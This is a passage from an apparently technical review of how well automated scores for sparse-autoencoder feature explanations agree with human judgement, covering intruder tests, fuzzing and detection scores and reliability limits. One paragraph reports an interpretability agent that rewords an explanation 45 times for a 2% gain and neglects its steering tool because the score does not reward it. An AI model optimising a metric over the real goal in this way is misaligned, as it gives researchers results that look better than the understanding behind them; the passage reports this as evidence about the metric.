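Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same share of "yes" answers but placed them at random. The reported figures imply that $p_e$ was above 0.6. Kappa was 0.49 between people and 0.60 between people and the model, each with an uncertainty of about 0.15, so the model agreed with people roughly as well as they agreed with each other. People disagreed with each other on nearly one example in five, so we shouldn't expect any scorer to match human answers perfectly.

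In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people explain SAE features and then take a detection-type test. Each annotator read marked passages in which a feature was active, wrote an explanation, and then picked which of 15 new passages should activate the feature. They did this for 30 features, and GPT-5-mini was the automated judge for the same features.

The three annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, and at least 96.7% of the time for each annotator. The features' scores agreed less closely. The correlations between the annotators' scores and the model's were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, with an average of 0.74.

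The 97.3% match and the correlation of 0.74 describe the same answers, although the match sounds much better. Each annotator made 450 predictions and differed from the model on only about 12. But the average scores for these kinds of SAE were above 0.9, so most features scored close together near the top. Changing one answer out of 15 moves a feature's score by 0.07, which is enough to reorder many of them. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 30 features, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.81 for the second annotator and 0.72 to 0.93 for the third.

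The passages in the test were mostly easy. In the example Jin and colleagues give, the explanation is about round or circular shapes, and most of the passages without a word for such a shape are about unrelated things like trading or Facebook. But one passage mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports season, which tests whether the judge understands that the explanation is about shapes.

The annotators also worked from their own explanations. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini suggests that people and models find similar patterns in the same passages, but it doesn't show whether a person who had read only the model's explanation could have sorted the new passages.

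### Finding the intruder without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose compared people and models on a test that doesn't require an explanation of the feature. Chang and colleagues used a similar test in 2009 on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. They added an unrelated word to a topic and asked people to find it. Later researchers tested units in image-recognition networks by showing people two images and asking which one strongly activates the unit. A topic or unit counts as interpretable if people usually succeed and agree with each other.

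In Paulo and Belrose's version, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength and have their active tokens marked. The fifth is the intruder, which activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens marked. A judge who guessed would pick the intruder 20% of the time.

The two researchers did the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2-135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The next table shows how human accuracy on each feature correlated with its automated scores.

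| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Fuzzing scores predicted human accuracy on the intruder test about as well as a language model's accuracy on the same test did, even though fuzzing needs a written explanation and the intruder test doesn't. Writing the explanation therefore seems to lose little information on average. With 105 features, the 95% interval for the correlation with human accuracy is about 0.68 to 0.84 for fuzzing and 0.32 to 0.62 for detection, so fuzzing is clearly the better predictor here. In Paulo and Belrose's earlier preprint, which covered 56 features, the correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection.

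Some of that lead may come from the marks. The marks in the intruder passage fall on random words, so a person can often spot it because its marked words don't belong with those in the other passages. A fuzzing scorer can reject distractors in much the same way, but a detection scorer sees no marks. Running the human test without marks would show how much this matters.

Agreement with human judgement also depends on the language model. On the intruder test itself, the correlation between model and human accuracy was 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder just 27% of the time. People usually did better than the models, which Paulo and Belrose find reassuring because it suggests the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

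Two researchers' accuracies correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five sets of passages per feature. Samples that small would normally produce a lower correlation if the two had seen different passages, so they probably judged the same ones. If so, the correlation is good evidence that people agree on particular passages, but weaker evidence that they would rank features the same way on new ones. Both researchers know SAE features well, and people without that experience might do worse.

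Example embedding scoring uses less compute and also works without an explanation. A small embedding model converts passages into lists of numbers, and the score measures whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to inactive ones. The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.42 with the unmodified model. It rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the model on about 300 features from another network that all scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection.

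In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one, the intruder, did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Strong activations therefore tend to share a visible pattern that weak ones lack.

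### Whether people write explanations that score well

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison of explainers, the human's explanations scored about as well on fuzzing as those of the best language models. On simulation, the human's explanations scored higher, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People can therefore write explanations that language models can use.

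Parkhamchuk and Payne got a very different result in *Automating interpretability with agents*. They began by reading delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A good explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, hold up against attempts to disprove it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 explanations, 19 failed by these criteria.

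| Problem | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, though the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the wrong explanations was "short substrings", for a feature active on tokens ending in "u". One of the long explanations used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges for a feature about times in formal event announcements. The failure rate of 38% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%. It also depends on the criteria, because an explanation that accurately describes a feature's inputs but omits the feature's effect on the output can fail them and still deserve a high fuzzing score.

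Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model with tools for testing hypotheses about a feature. They also asked interpretability researchers to write explanations. The researchers could try their own prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model with the feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated explanations and ran the evaluations. The table gives average scores for 27 features.

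| Author of the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.9% | 58.0% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 76.5% | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| delphi | 78.8% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one of the 27 features. On fuzzing, their explanations scored 20 points below delphi's and not far above guessing.

### Why the experts scored so badly

The experts may have written worse explanations. They had more information than delphi, but someone can know a lot about a feature and still describe it unclearly. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' explanations better by their own criteria, but no independent readers compared the two sets. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which used a survey about features of image models, also found that a language model did better than people, both at writing explanations and at predicting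 activations from them, although the comparison of explanations covered only two features.

Alternatively, the experts' explanations may have had qualities that the score doesn't measure, or even penalises. For one feature, delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert's explanation scored 59%, although it also covers "so far". A scorer that followed it should still have recognised every "so far", so the low score probably reflects how the scorer handled the wording.

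Another feature is active when the next token is likely to be about applications. The expert's explanation described what the feature predicts and scored 55% on detection, while delphi's described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%. Knowing what a feature predicts may be more useful to a researcher, but it gives a scorer little help in recognising the preceding text, which is what detection tests.

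The expert explained a third feature as grammatical words in nonstandard uses. This explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so scores this low suggest that the scorer used the explanation but systematically drew the wrong conclusions from it.

The experts' embedding scores were less than two points below delphi's, which also suggests that their explanations contained relevant information. Embedding scoring only compares an explanation's meaning with the passages, so no language model has to apply the explanation as a rule. The experts did badly even on five features whose pattern should have been easy to see, because at least half of each feature's activation came from a single token. Averaged over the three scores, the experts got 70.0% on these features and delphi got 89.5%.

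Together, these results suggest that the score measured something other than what the experts valued. Human explanations scored as well as automated ones in Paulo and colleagues' study, which also supports this view. We don't know how much the two groups' instructions differed, but Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote to meet five criteria, only some of which help a scorer. Chen found that a rule that ignored the explanation could reach 0.979 on stored fuzzing examples, so a good explanation isn't necessary for a high score on some tests.

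The agent's behaviour is further evidence. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's, and it rarely used the steering tool because knowing a feature's effects didn't improve its score. For one feature, it reworded the explanation 45 times to gain about 2%. A simple script beat both the agent and delphi by trying several strategies and keeping the highest-scoring explanation, though choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result.

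Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three methods may be close to the highest score the features allow. They call the experts' low scores weak evidence for this, but a ceiling near delphi's 79% on fuzzing wouldn't explain why the experts scored only 59%. The best average score of any method fell from 91.6% on features dominated by one token to 76.7% on the most diffuse ones, which is better evidence for a ceiling. Still, three methods doing worse on a feature doesn't prove that no better explanation of it exists.

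A fairly simple experiment, which none of the studies here ran, could separate these readings. One group of people would get the experts' explanations and another would get delphi's, and both would sort the same marked examples. If people did better with the experts' explanations while the language model did better with delphi's, the problem would be the scorer.

### Whether people can predict or use the feature

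Someone who understands a feature should be able to predict where it will be active in new text. Tian and colleagues' study suggests that this is harder than recognising a feature's examples. Their annotators couldn't distinguish most of the imitations that failed to activate a feature from its real examples. A person who relied on that resemblance would have wrongly predicted that the feature would be active on those texts.

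A more demanding test is to replace a feature's true activations with predicted ones while the language model is running. If the predictions are good, the model should still work nearly as well. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from trying this in earlier work. Small errors on each feature might add up when many features are active at once, so the predictions could be too inaccurate to run the model even when each feature is easy to recognise on its own.

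An explanation's usefulness also depends on its purpose. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked experts to rate 54 hypotheses about how AI agents behaved during training, without telling them which method produced each. For 20 hypotheses from single SAE features, the automated score predicted the experts' judgement of interpretability 85% of the time and of helpfulness 75% of the time, a difference of only two hypotheses. The experts also gave high ratings to hypotheses from a language model that summarised the agents' behaviour, probably because these described long-term strategies, which a single feature is unlikely to capture however clear its explanation.

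### How an unreliable score can agree with people

The correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 seem to conflict with the low intraclass correlations that van der Ben and colleagues found for fuzzing, because a score that changes a lot between runs can't correlate strongly with anything else.

To see why, suppose a feature's fuzzing score $X$ is the sum of a stable part $T$ and random error, while the human measure $Y$ is the sum of a stable part $U$ and its own random error. If the errors are independent, they don't affect the covariance between $X$ and $Y$, but they do increase the variance of each. The observed correlation is therefore

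$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}(T,U)\sqrt{R_XR_Y}\le\sqrt{R_X}$$

where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities, meaning the shares of variance that come from the stable parts. Statisticians call this effect attenuation.

Van der Ben and colleagues' best reliability for fuzzing was 0.35, which limits its correlation with the human measure to $\sqrt{0.35}=0.59$. Reaching that limit would require perfect human measurements and a perfect match between $T$ and $U$. If the human measure had a reliability of 0.8, the limit would be 0.53. For their other model, the reliability across draws was 0.16, so the limit is 0.40 even with perfect human measurements.

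Sampling error could just about explain the rating study's result, because its interval for fuzzing starts at 0.56. The limit is also too strict for this study, because people rated the same explanation that the scorer used, so a poor explanation would lower both the rating and the score. Van der Ben and colleagues instead wrote a new explanation for each draw, and any resulting change in the score counts as error.

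This doesn't apply to the intruder study, because people didn't see an explanation. Its correlation of 0.77 requires the fuzzing scores to have a reliability of at least $0.77^2=0.59$, and the lower end of its interval, 0.68, requires at least 0.46. The fuzzing scores in that study must therefore have been more reliable than van der Ben and colleagues'.

The two sets of results can both be right because the tests were very different. The table compares van der Ben and colleagues' test with Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up.

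| | Paulo and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models containing the features | mainly Gemma 2 9B | Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B |
| Test examples per feature | 100 activating, 100 distractors | probably 10 of each |
| Wrong marks | in inactive text | apparently in activating text |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |
| Worked examples in the prompt | yes | no |
| Typical score | median of 0.76 | averages of 0.51 to 0.57 |
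| Standard deviation across features | about 0.14 | about 0.045 for Pythia |

The last row probably matters most. A reliability of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.045 implies that random error had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If the same amount of error affected scores with a standard deviation of 0.14, the reliability would be

$$1-\frac{0.036^2}{0.14^2}\approx0.93$$

and the limit on the correlation would rise to 0.97. The error might be larger in Paulo and colleagues' set-up, since a new explanation can change a score more when explanations make a real difference to the scorer. But it would have to be more than twice as large before a correlation of 0.77 became impossible.

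The evidence that fuzzing tracks human judgement comes from tests where the scorer could do the task and scores varied widely between features. The correlation of 0.69 therefore doesn't show that fuzzing scores agree with human judgement in a paper where the average score is 0.55.
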